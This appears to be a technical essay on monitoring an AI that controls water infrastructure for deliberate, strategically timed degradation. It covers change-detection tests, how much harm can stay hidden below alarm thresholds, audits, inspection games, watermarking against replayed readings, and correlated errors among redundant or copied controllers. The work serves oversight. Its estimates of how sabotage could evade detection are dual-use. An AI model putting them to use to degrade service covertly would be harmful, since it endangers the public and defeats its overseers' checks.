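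CUSUM's detection delay depends on γ, the mean number of jobs between false alarms, and I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average score per job after the rise, 0.0000489. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Lorden proved a limit in 1971: as γ becomes very large, no test can keep its worst-case expected delay much below ln(γ)/I, and CUSUM achieves this limit. With γ at one million, or an average of one false alarm every 100 days, the formula gives a delay of about 282,000 jobs, which is 28 days and some 280 extra failures.

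This is only a first-order approximation, and a poor one for a rise this small. It goes with a threshold of ln(γ), or 13.8, which guarantees at least a million jobs between false alarms but in practice gives vastly more. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, has exact formulas for a smooth, continuous version of the problem. With threshold ν they are:

- mean time between false alarms = (e^ν − ν − 1)/I
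- mean delay = (ν − 1 + e^−ν)/I

At a threshold of 13.8, the mean time between false alarms is about 20 billion jobs, or more than 5,000 years. A threshold of about 4.0 gives the million jobs the operator wanted and reduces the expected delay to about 61,000 jobs, which means six days and about 60 extra failures. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is strictly optimal by Lorden's criterion, not only in the limit, when the threshold makes the mean time between false alarms exactly γ.

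Real totals jump at each failure instead of moving smoothly, so it would be wise to check the threshold by simulation. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes a method in which the analyst simulates many normal histories of a fixed length, records the highest total in each, and sets the threshold so that only the acceptable share of these totals exceed it. The length has to be fixed because any CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm.

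Drift also makes CUSUM less effective. By a rough calculation, the daily drift described above would cause the threshold of 4.0 to produce a false alarm every week or two instead of every 100 days. Adjusting the scores to allow for the drift brings false alarms back to one every 100 days, but detecting the rise to 1.1% then takes about 17 days.

Lorden's criterion assumes the worst possible run of results just before the change, which critics consider too pessimistic. Moustakides defends it for cases where the observed history may influence when the change occurs. A controlling AI that can read its own failure record could use it to choose when to start degrading performance, so the pessimism seems appropriate here. Moustakides also shows that a test can detect changes faster if they can begin only at known, infrequent times. An operator could use this to look for bugs introduced by software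 updates, but deliberate degradation could also begin between updates.

### Many metrics at once

Imperial College uses CUSUM to monitor English hospitals. Its system has generated monthly alerts on 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The team that built it says one of its early alerts was critical in triggering the investigation of Stafford Hospital that exposed severe failings in emergency care.

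Watching so many series increases the number of false alarms. If an operator ran 122 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, about six would signal with nothing wrong, and the chance of at least one would be 99.8%. The simplest correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 100 metrics, each test gets 0.05% instead of 5%. If every metric covers all 10,000 daily jobs, detecting a rise to 1.1% then takes about 17 days instead of six. That is a fairly small delay for a standard a hundred times stricter. When the metrics move together, this correction is stricter than necessary, so the delay could be shorter.

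More often, each metric covers only part of the network, and splitting the data can either help or hurt. Suppose the example network is divided into 100 districts with 100 jobs a day each. If the ten extra failures are scattered evenly, detecting them from a single district's data would take nearly two years. If all ten fall in one district, its failure rate jumps from 1% to 11%. An alarm set at seven failures in a day would catch that on the first day more than 90% of the time, with a false alarm risk per district well below 0.05%. The alarm calculation uses exact binomial probabilities because the normal approximation behind the sample-size formula is unsafe for 100 jobs; NIST suggests at least 500 when the rate is 1%. It is sensible to run both network-wide and district tests and divide the false alarm allowance between them.

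### Replaying the same jobs

Much of the noise in these comparisons arises because some jobs are harder than others. The operator can remove this noise by giving two controllers the same jobs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this idea at Amazon to test whether making a language model cheaper to run has damaged it. They run the original and altered models on the same test items and compare the results one by one. Items on which both succeed or both fail don't show which model is better. On the remaining items, the altered model should do worse about half the time if the two are equally accurate, so doing worse clearly more often than that is evidence of damage. The method adapts a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947.

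For an infrastructure service, the operator could save the readings and requests behind each job, then replay them in a simulator through both today's controller and a stored copy of the version accepted at handover. Suppose only today's version fails on 0.2% of jobs, and only the stored version fails on 0.1%. The difference is again 0.1 percentage points, but about 18,500 replayed jobs would be enough to detect it. The versions would disagree on some 56 of those jobs, with today's version failing on roughly 37 and the stored version on 19. Testing the versions on two separate samples would take about 128,000 jobs each. Changes in the weather would not skew the replay comparison either, because both versions would run under the same conditions.

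With this approach, Kübler and colleagues could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. They also found that disagreement alone is weak evidence of a loss, because the same language model can give different answers on different hardware, or when it runs alongside different requests, even with its deliberate randomness switched off. Stronger evidence is one version being wrong more often than the other when they disagree. They recommend dropping items on which the versions are unlikely to differ, and they cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative items. An operator could likewise concentrate on difficult jobs, though this would show only whether the controller had got worse, not how much worse it was in everyday service.

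Repeating each job helps a little more. Miller calculates that, when question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers to each question halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. He complains that AI developers usually report scores without error bars. On a test with 164 questions, the size of one popular coding benchmark, a model that gets 85% right has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a two-point drop would be indistinguishable from noise. Anthropic admitted that it had relied on noisy evaluations before its 2025 bugs came to light, and errors of this size make that admission easier to understand.

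Replays test only the AI's decisions, so a simulator that models the pumps as healthy will not reveal that the real ones have gone without maintenance. An AI that can tell a replay from live operation might also behave differently during the replay.

### Rare catastrophes

Rates are almost useless for the failures that matter most. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a trade column from Process Excellence Network, gives the rule that 300 trials without a failure support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed is about three divided by the rate to be ruled out.

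Suppose the old controller allowed one serious flood in ten years. By the same rule, the operator would need 30 years without a flood to be 95% confident that the AI's flood rate was below one in ten years. If the AI doubled the flood rate, the chance of a flood in any one year would rise from about 10% to 18%, so most years would have no flood under either controller. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power would need around 90 years of records to detect the doubling.

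The ordinary failure rate doesn't show whether floods have become more likely. By that measure, an AI controller that cut daily failures from 100 to 90 while doubling the risk of a flood would look like an improvement. The operator would do better to count more common events that precede a flood, such as reservoirs coming within a few centimetres of overflowing, or relief valves sticking when tested. These happen often enough for the calculations above to work. Engineers would then need to estimate how much a rise in these near misses increases the risk of a flood.

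### Detection times in the example network

The table uses a baseline of 1.0% and 10,000 jobs a day. The fixed tests have a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and start when the change does. The drift is the independent daily variation of 0.2 percentage points, counted in whole days. For CUSUM, the table gives the mean delay from the smooth approximation, tuned to each rise, with a false alarm every 100 days on average. That setting makes CUSUM look better than it is for the smallest change. At 1.01%, the alarm comes after 56 days on average, but it would come after 100 with no change, so the operator would learn very little from it.

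| New failure rate | Extra failures a day | Fixed test, chance only | Fixed test, with drift | CUSUM, chance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 100 | 2 hours | 1 day | 4 hours |
| 1.5% | 50 | 7 hours | 2 days | 13 hours |
| 1.2% | 20 | 1.6 days | 8 days | 2.3 days |
| 1.1% | 10 | 6.3 days | 31 days | 6.1 days |
| 1.05% | 5 | 25 days | 124 days | 15 days |
| 1.01% | 1 | 614 days | 8.5 years | 56 days |

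## Detecting a system that adapts to the checks

The sample sizes and delays calculated so far assume that the size and timing of a decline do not depend on the test. This is reasonable for ordinary failure, since a sticking valve sticks regardless of the operator's threshold. But a controlling AI that degraded a service on purpose could take the threshold into account, much as Stuxnet's makers seem to have kept their damage modest. The six-day test detects a rise to 1.1% four times in five, but the system could cause a smaller rise, which the test would detect less often.

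The operator therefore has to estimate its exposure, meaning how much harm could pass the checks with only a small chance of detection.

### What a single test leaves exposed

Suppose the operator runs one test at the end of a period of n jobs, with the same 5% false alarm rate as before and so the same alarm line, 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For a count of failures, one standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Extra failures move the mean towards the line. The chance of an alarm reaches 10% when the gap has shrunk to 1.282 standard deviations, so a system that accepts a 10% chance of detection can add 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.363 standard deviations:

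hidden excess ≈ 0.36√(np(1 − p))

In the example network, that is 3.6 failures over one day or 69 over a year. The false alarm rate accounts for half of the 10%, so the 69 failures add only five percentage points to the chance of an alarm. A system willing to accept a 50% chance of detection could add 313 failures a year. Nobody knows how much risk an AI would accept, so the exposure is best stated as a range.

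The number of excess failures that can stay hidden grows with the square root of the time, so the total keeps rising even as the rate falls. Over ten years, a system could hide 218 failures, about one every 17 days, compared with one every five days over a single year.

Daily and yearly tests catch different patterns of added failures. An operator who checked only daily counts could miss 3.6 added failures a day, or about 1,300 a year, which a yearly test would almost certainly catch. With only the yearly test, all 69 failures could be added on one day and the operator might not find out for months, although a daily test would almost certainly have caught them. The yearly test's power depends only on the total number of failures added. A CUSUM test helps detect declines that last weeks.

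These figures leave out errors in the baseline, which can hide additional failures in numbers that grow in proportion to time. If the baseline is uncertain by 0.01 percentage points (one standard deviation), the one-year exposure rises from 69 to about 150 failures, and the ten-year exposure rises from 218 to about 1,340.

### The square-root law

The square root also appears in other fields where one side hides a signal in noise. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that a radio sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n from a listening warden in n uses of a noisy channel, provided she knows a lower bound on the warden's noise. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either the warden almost surely detects her or the recipient can't read the message.

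The reason is the same as in the example network. For a weak signal, the evidence in each reading grows with the square of the signal's power, and the warden's total evidence is n times the evidence in one reading. To keep that total constant as n grows, the sender has to reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n, so the amount sent over n readings grows as n × 1/√n, or √n. For a controlling AI, the extra failure rate corresponds to the signal's power.

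The limit holds for any test the warden could run on the readings. Bash and colleagues measure his performance by adding his false alarm rate to his missed detection rate. A sum of 1 is no better than guessing. The yearly test above scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. The best possible alarm line would only lower the sum to 0.86, and it would raise a false alarm in 43% of normal years.

The comparison is inexact because sabotage needs no partner to decode it, but the proof still suggests a remedy. The sender can hide a message only because the warden's readings are noisy. Similarly, an operator who explains more of the normal variation in failures makes sabotage harder to hide, though halving the amount that can be hidden means cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter.

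Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, found a related limit for machinery. In their model an attacker replaces the commands sent to a plant, while the controller's software predicts each sensor reading and compares it with the real one. They describe stealth by a number ε, which caps how quickly any detector can drive its false alarm rate towards zero while still catching most attacks. For a plant with one sensor, the attack can add at most δ − 1 to the mean squared prediction error, in units of the normal variance of the gap between prediction and reading. Here δ is the larger solution of:

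δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ

At ε = 0, where no detector does better than a guess, δ is 1 and the attacker can do no harm by this measure. The limit on harm is about 0.02 at ε = 0.0001 and about 0.21 at ε = 0.01. A hundred times more evidence allows roughly ten times more harm, so the limit again grows roughly as the square root of the evidence.

The two results differ because the control model holds the evidence per step, ε, constant, while the other holds the total constant. With a fixed ε, evidence accumulates at every step, and a patient operator will eventually have enough to detect the attacker. If the attacker instead keeps the total evidence constant over n steps, ε has to shrink as 1/n and the harm per step as 1/√n, so the total harm again grows as √n.

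Bai and colleagues assume a linear plant with Gaussian noise, sensors that haven't been tampered with, and an internal state that can be inferred from the readings. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a bearing that no sensor monitors. This is a serious gap when the concern is strategic neglect, and a better detector won't close it.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long had to plan for an opponent who knows their tests. Operators of a plant that dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium can't count the plutonium item by item, so they measure what comes in, what goes out and what is in stock. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. MUF is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error.

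The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how inspectors test the figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). They combine the measurement errors into a standard deviation for MUF, then check whether the actual figure is further from zero than error would explain, usually with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The agency uses the term "diversion into MUF" for removing material and relying on measurement error to hide the loss. It accepts that the chance of detecting this is low where measurements are poor or the plant is very large.

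The agency also separates abrupt diversion, where a large amount is taken at once, from protracted diversion, where small amounts add up over the accounting period. It sets a goal for detecting each, based on the harm the material could do. Amounts are measured in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. How soon inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts, which the agency estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

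An operator could set goals in the same way, for example by calculating how many neglected backup pumps would leave a district without water in a heatwave, and how soon. If that number of pumps is smaller than the exposure, counting failures will not protect the district.

Missing plutonium is harder for inspectors to detect when the total amount processed is larger. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a group that campaigns on nuclear issues, points out that material unaccounted for (MUF) can stay below one significant quantity each year but add up to more than that over several years. The Tokai plant in Japan separated 259 kg in 2004, and the larger Rokkasho plant was about to separate some 3.5 tonnes in tests. A 1% measurement error would be 2.6 kg at Tokai and 35 kg at Rokkasho.

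### Two discrepancies

In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculated, but denied that anyone had illicitly removed any (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). The shortfall was more than 25 significant quantities, though only about 3% of what the plant should have produced. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the science ministry had concluded by April that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed in storage, and another 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. The ministry attributed the remaining 59 kg, still more than seven significant quantities, to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes.

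The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted material, and part of its evidence was independent. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that in 1996 the agency and Japan agreed on random sampling of the liquid waste. The results, which Japan received in 1998, differed from the plant's declarations, and the plant then improved its measurements. Longer records would not have solved this because, as the IAEA notes, repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error.

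At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, staff made the opposite mistake and took a real loss for an accounting error. A pipe had been leaking into a sealed cell, possibly since July 2004. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that a comparison of material sent and received fell slightly outside tolerance in July and August 2004. In March 2005, staff put a large discrepancy down to the complicated calculation. A new calculation in April confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, and a camera then showed 83,000 litres of radioactive liquid on the cell floor. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* adds that the liquid held 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities.

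The cause was metal fatigue, after designers had removed the blocks that stopped a tank from swaying. The cell also had a level gauge, but it had given more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months, and staff had investigated two of them. The gauge read normal when the camera went in. Accounting detected the loss when the gauge did not because it compared the material at two ends of a process, but it could not show whether the missing material had leaked or somebody had taken it.

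Infrastructure has quantities that should balance too. A utility can compare the water it pumps into a district with the water it delivers. It can also look for neglected maintenance by comparing the number of pump seals it bought with the number fitted plus the number left in the store. If the AI's records show 40 seals replaced and the store holds 12 more than it should, somebody has to inspect the pumps.

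### Random audits

In the example network, the equivalent of the random sampling at Tokai is for a person to go back and check the work itself after a job is finished. If the operator audits a random 2% of all jobs, or 200 a day, the chance of catching at least one of the 69 degraded jobs in a year is 1 − 0.98⁶⁹, or 75%, provided the auditors recognise the damage in every degraded job they check. If they recognise it only half the time, each degraded job has a 1% chance of discovery, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%.

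The IAEA makes the same distinction between the probability of selecting a defective item and that of identifying it. Its formula for the sample size is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. The agency's usual levels for 1 − β are 20%, 50% and 90%. To reach 90% with 69 degraded jobs, the operator would need to audit about 330 jobs a day, or 660 if half the audits fail to recognise damage.

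With audits, unlike with failure counts, the exposure does not keep growing over time. If 2% of jobs are audited, the chance of discovery reaches 10% after about five degraded jobs, or about ten if only half the audits of degraded jobs detect the degradation. These numbers are the same over one year or ten, because the chance depends on how many jobs are degraded, not on how many ordinary failures occur.

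That advantage depends on auditors telling degraded jobs from ordinary failures. In a year they would check 73,000 jobs, including about 730 ordinary failures and on average 1.4 of the degraded jobs. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary failures, they would raise about seven false flags a year and only one or two true ones.

It seems sensible to divide the audits between failed jobs and apparently successful ones, since nobody knows in advance which kind of damage to expect. If damage always appeared as a failed job, it would be better to audit only failures. There are about 100 failures a day, so half the effort would cover them all, although the same 1% error rate would then produce about 365 false flags a year. Audits of apparently successful jobs are meant to catch damage that hasn't yet caused a failure, such as a repair that will last one year instead of ten.

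### What the inspected party knows

Statistics alone isn't enough to decide how often to audit a party that may respond to the audits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s and extends hypothesis testing to cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants first of all to deter violations, and to detect them quickly and with high probability if they happen anyway.

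In a simple version, suppose the system gains g from each degraded job that nobody discovers and loses L if somebody does. If a is the chance of discovery for each job, degradation doesn't pay once aL is at least (1 − a)g, which means:

a ≥ g/(g + L)

If the system loses 99 times as much from discovery as it gains from a hidden job, the threshold is a 1% chance of discovery. The operator just reaches it by auditing 2% of jobs and recognising half the damage. If the system loses only nine times as much, the threshold is 10%, and the operator has to audit a fifth of all jobs at the same recognition rate.

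Audits cost money, so an operator who expects good behaviour is tempted to stop them, which gives the AI a reason to degrade its work again. Without a commitment, the equilibrium is that the operator sometimes audits and the AI sometimes violates. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which they call leadership. In this example the operator would publish an audit rate slightly above the threshold and keep to it, because audits at that rate deter degradation even if they never find any. The choice of jobs to audit has to stay secret, so it is best to decide at random after each job is finished, using a source of randomness that the AI can't read.

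Another branch of the theory deals with inspectors who have a fixed number of visits to make over a longer period. If the inspected party can count the visits, it knows when none are left. Deciding whether to audit each job by an independent random draw avoids this, because 20 audits this morning don't make another this afternoon any less likely. However, the daily audit workload then varies.

Inspection games assume that the inspected party understands the penalty and wants to avoid it. That may be true of a government with a nuclear plant. It is less clear what would count as a loss for an AI that runs infrastructure, or whether it would believe what the operator announces. A system that degrades jobs because of a flaw in its target might not respond to deterrence at all, so the operator should set the audit rate high enough to be useful for detection even if the audits deter nothing.

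### Checking that readings are live

Audits and accounts are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. In a replay attack, recorded readings replace live ones, as in the earlier version of Stuxnet. Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence, now called physical watermarking, in *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). The operator adds a small random signal to the commands and checks whether the plant responds to that signal as a model predicts (*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, 2018).

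*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains how the check works. The operator predicts the next reading from the last reading and the current command, including the random signal, then subtracts the prediction from the reading the sensor reports. If the readings are live, the difference is ordinary noise, unrelated to the signal. Replayed readings reflect the commands sent when they were recorded, so the current signal affects the prediction but not the reading. The difference is then correlated with the signal, which a standard statistical test can detect.

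Suppose a pump delivers 100 litres a second, and the flow varies independently from second to second with a standard deviation of 5. Each second, the operator randomly raises or lowers the flow by 1 litre a second, which is too little to see on a chart. The operator then multiplies each change (+1 or −1) by that second's departure from 100 and averages the results. The average will be about 1 if the readings are live and about 0 if they are a replay. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the operator needs about 160 readings, which takes less than three minutes.

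The nudges make control slightly worse, raising the variance of the flow from 25 to 26, or by 4%. Halving their size would cut that increase to 1% but make the test take about four times as long. Designers usually look for the signal that gives the best detection for a tolerable loss of control. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) measures the loss as a weighted average of squared deviations, with weights the operator chooses. Such an average may understate the harm to equipment that wears out through constant small adjustments, such as valves.

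Much of the theory concerns linear systems. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends it to equipment that runs continuously under digital control. The operator also needs a good model of how the plant responds. As a pump wears, its response changes, and an outdated model can cause false alarms of tampering.

When an AI controls the pump, the most important question is where the signal enters. If the AI generates the signal or can read it, a correct response no longer shows that the readings are genuine. Separate equipment has to add the signal after the AI issues its command, and the operator needs to run the check on a computer the AI can't access. Even then, a pass shows only that the sensor is reporting the pump's current state, so an AI that was neglecting the pump would also pass.

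## Using redundant systems and backups as checks

A watermark can confirm that a pump's readings are live, but it can't show whether the controller made a good decision. To judge the decision, the operator needs something to compare it with. A second controller can provide this by computing its own decision from the same readings, even if only the first is allowed to act.

Engineers have done this with ordinary software for decades. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors control the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a fixed delay. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between them turned the lights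 red. Neither system needs to identify which program is wrong, because the aircraft has backup procedures and a stopped train is safe. A water network can't stop for long, so its operator has to find out which controller to trust.

If the AI idles a pump that the second controller would have run, the operator can examine a particular job, time and set of readings, which is much more information than a failure count provides. But the second controller may be the one at fault, or both choices may be acceptable. Even if the AI was wrong, the disagreement isn't evidence that it acted deliberately, because a bug or an outdated forecast would produce the same disagreement. Collecting more disagreements may not help. Bulusu points out that deliberate faults are often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary disturbances by statistics alone.

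### The arithmetic of independence

If every failure in the example network comes from a wrong decision, and the second controller is also wrong 1% of the time, independently of the AI, then both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the jobs, or one in 10,000, which is one a day. Exactly one of them would be wrong on about 198 jobs a day. Auditors who examined those 198 would see 99 of the AI's 100 failures. If the AI added ten more failures, the auditors would see nearly all ten, whereas a random audit of 200 jobs would include 0.2 of them on average.

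The multiplication is valid only if a failure by one controller makes a failure by the other no more likely. In general, if each fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then:

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.1, both are wrong on about 11 jobs a day instead of one. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is about 50, so the comparison could miss half of the AI's failures. (It misses a shared failure only when both controllers give the same wrong answer. Two different wrong answers still disagree.)

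When supposedly independent components fail together, it is usually because of a single shared cause, which is known as common-cause failure. Two controllers may share a sensor, a power supply or a software library, or may have received the same mistaken instruction from the operator.

A low average correlation is also not enough if the AI can predict the second controller's mistakes. The second controller makes about 100 a day, and an AI that gave the same wrong answer in ten of those cases would add ten failures without causing any disagreements. The operator should therefore keep the second controller's answers, and any record of its weak points, where the AI can't read them.

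### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Nine programs from Virginia and 18 from Irvine passed.

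Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and any discrepancy counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs. A program from Irvine also failed on all 323, so it would have been wrong every time it was needed as a check on the Virginia program. Chance would predict less than one shared failure between the two.

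The programmers had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

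The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The result applies to one problem, as Knight and Leveson acknowledge. They also say it shows that multiple versions are less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some advocates of the method objected anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about what the experiment had done.

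An operator can measure how often two controllers fail together in everyday work. After about 30,000 jobs without a joint failure, or three days in the example network, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion, at the same confidence, would take about 800 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at such low rates neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming that failures are independent.

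### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification, 23 models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they tried to generate, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

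Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program mean. The worst group of three failed only 419 times.

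That is encouraging for an operator who suspects one controller, since a degraded controller would stand out among healthy ones. The 419 remaining failures are a warning that a vote will confirm mistakes that most of the controllers share.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this similarity, since accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together.

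Some wrong answers are also popular across models, so one third underestimates how often two models would agree by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating chance agreement from other models' mistakes on each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found more agreement on wrong answers than this estimate predicted.

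The researchers also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models overlap least. They compressed the text of two models' answers together, as a file-compression program would, to measure how many patterns the answers shared beyond the frequencies of individual characters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Differences in meaning did not predict this agreement, which was 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other. The association with text similarity is modest, but an operator could use the method to choose between candidate models before buying one as a check.

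*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Part of any such correlation is bad luck, because forecasters who give the same sensible odds will all look wrong when an unlikely event happens. The models are also no longer new. But if the errors in two controllers' demand forecasts were this closely correlated, the second controller would rarely flag the first one's mistakes.

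Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. A controller that disagrees with all the others may therefore be worth auditing.

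### Copies of one model

The cheapest second controller is another copy of the first. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much copies improve reliability. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, took majority votes among groups of three, and divided the improvement in reliability by the improvement that independent failures would have given.

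The ratio was 0.43 across all groups. It was 0.27 for groups of three programs from the same model and 0.24 for groups of five. Using different models raised the ratio to 0.44, and the best pair of models reached 0.59 in groups of three. Prompting the models in different ways made little difference, so telling a copy to act as a sceptical reviewer, for example, may not make its errors much more independent.

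The overlap was worse on unusual inputs. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain on ordinary tests, compared with about 72% on tests at the limits of the problem. A controller's extreme inputs come during floods and heatwaves, when a check is most valuable. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models failed less like other models. One study used programs and the other used multiple-choice answers, and it isn't clear which is the better guide to decisions about pumps.

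These experiments measure honest mistakes, and there are further reasons to distrust copies when degradation is deliberate. If training gave the AI a reason to let backup pumps decay, a copy has the same reason to approve that decision. Two copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the other would do from what it would do itself. Corrupted training data would affect both copies, as would a malicious instruction hidden in a report they both read.

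A copy is still useful against faults outside the model. For example, running it on different hardware can help detect silent data corruption. To check the AI's judgement, the operator would do better to use a different model or something much simpler, such as a fixed rule that every district must have at least two working pumps. Such a rule can't determine the best schedule, but it's unlikely to be wrong in the same way as a language model.

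Separate machines can also fail together, and the fast16 software that SentinelLABS analysed was built to cause this. Particle.news' *SentinelOne Details 'Fast16,' Suspected Pre‑Stuxnet Sabotage Malware* lists three programs as likely targets, including MOHID, which models the movement of water. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the software almost certainly state-sponsored and says it was deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet, but Particle.news notes that the findings rest on limited evidence and still need independent checks. An operator could guard against such software by repeating important calculations on a clean computer kept off the network, or by comparing them with a rough estimate made by hand.

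### Agreement when one participant may lie

The checks so far assume that the operator can collect every controller's answer in one place. Controllers spread over a network have to exchange messages instead, and a faulty one can send different values to different neighbours. Around 1980, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how many participants such a network needs to reach agreement. They imagined Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. Engineers therefore call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault, whether it comes from a broken network card or a deliberate lie.

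Suppose controller A reads the level of a tank and has to send the reading to controllers B and C. All sound controllers must settle on the same value, and if A is sound, that value must be the one A sent.

Three controllers can't guarantee this if one may be faulty. Suppose first that A is sound and sends "full" to both B and C, but C is faulty and tells B that A sent it "empty". B has to settle on "full". Now suppose instead that A is faulty and sends "full" to B and "empty" to C, which C correctly reports to B. B has received the same messages as in the first case, so it must settle on "full". By the same reasoning, C must settle on "empty", the value it received from A, so B and C disagree even though both are sound.

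A fourth controller, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D. Each of those three passes the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If A is sound and D is faulty, B has "full" from A and C and an unreliable value from D, so it chooses "full", and so does C. If A is faulty, the other three are sound and all have the same three values, so they reach the same result.

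The argument extends to any number of faults. If 3f controllers could tolerate f faulty ones, then dividing them into three groups of f and treating each group as a single controller would solve the three-controller problem just shown to be impossible. Tolerating f arbitrary faults therefore takes at least 3f + 1 controllers, or four for one fault and seven for two.

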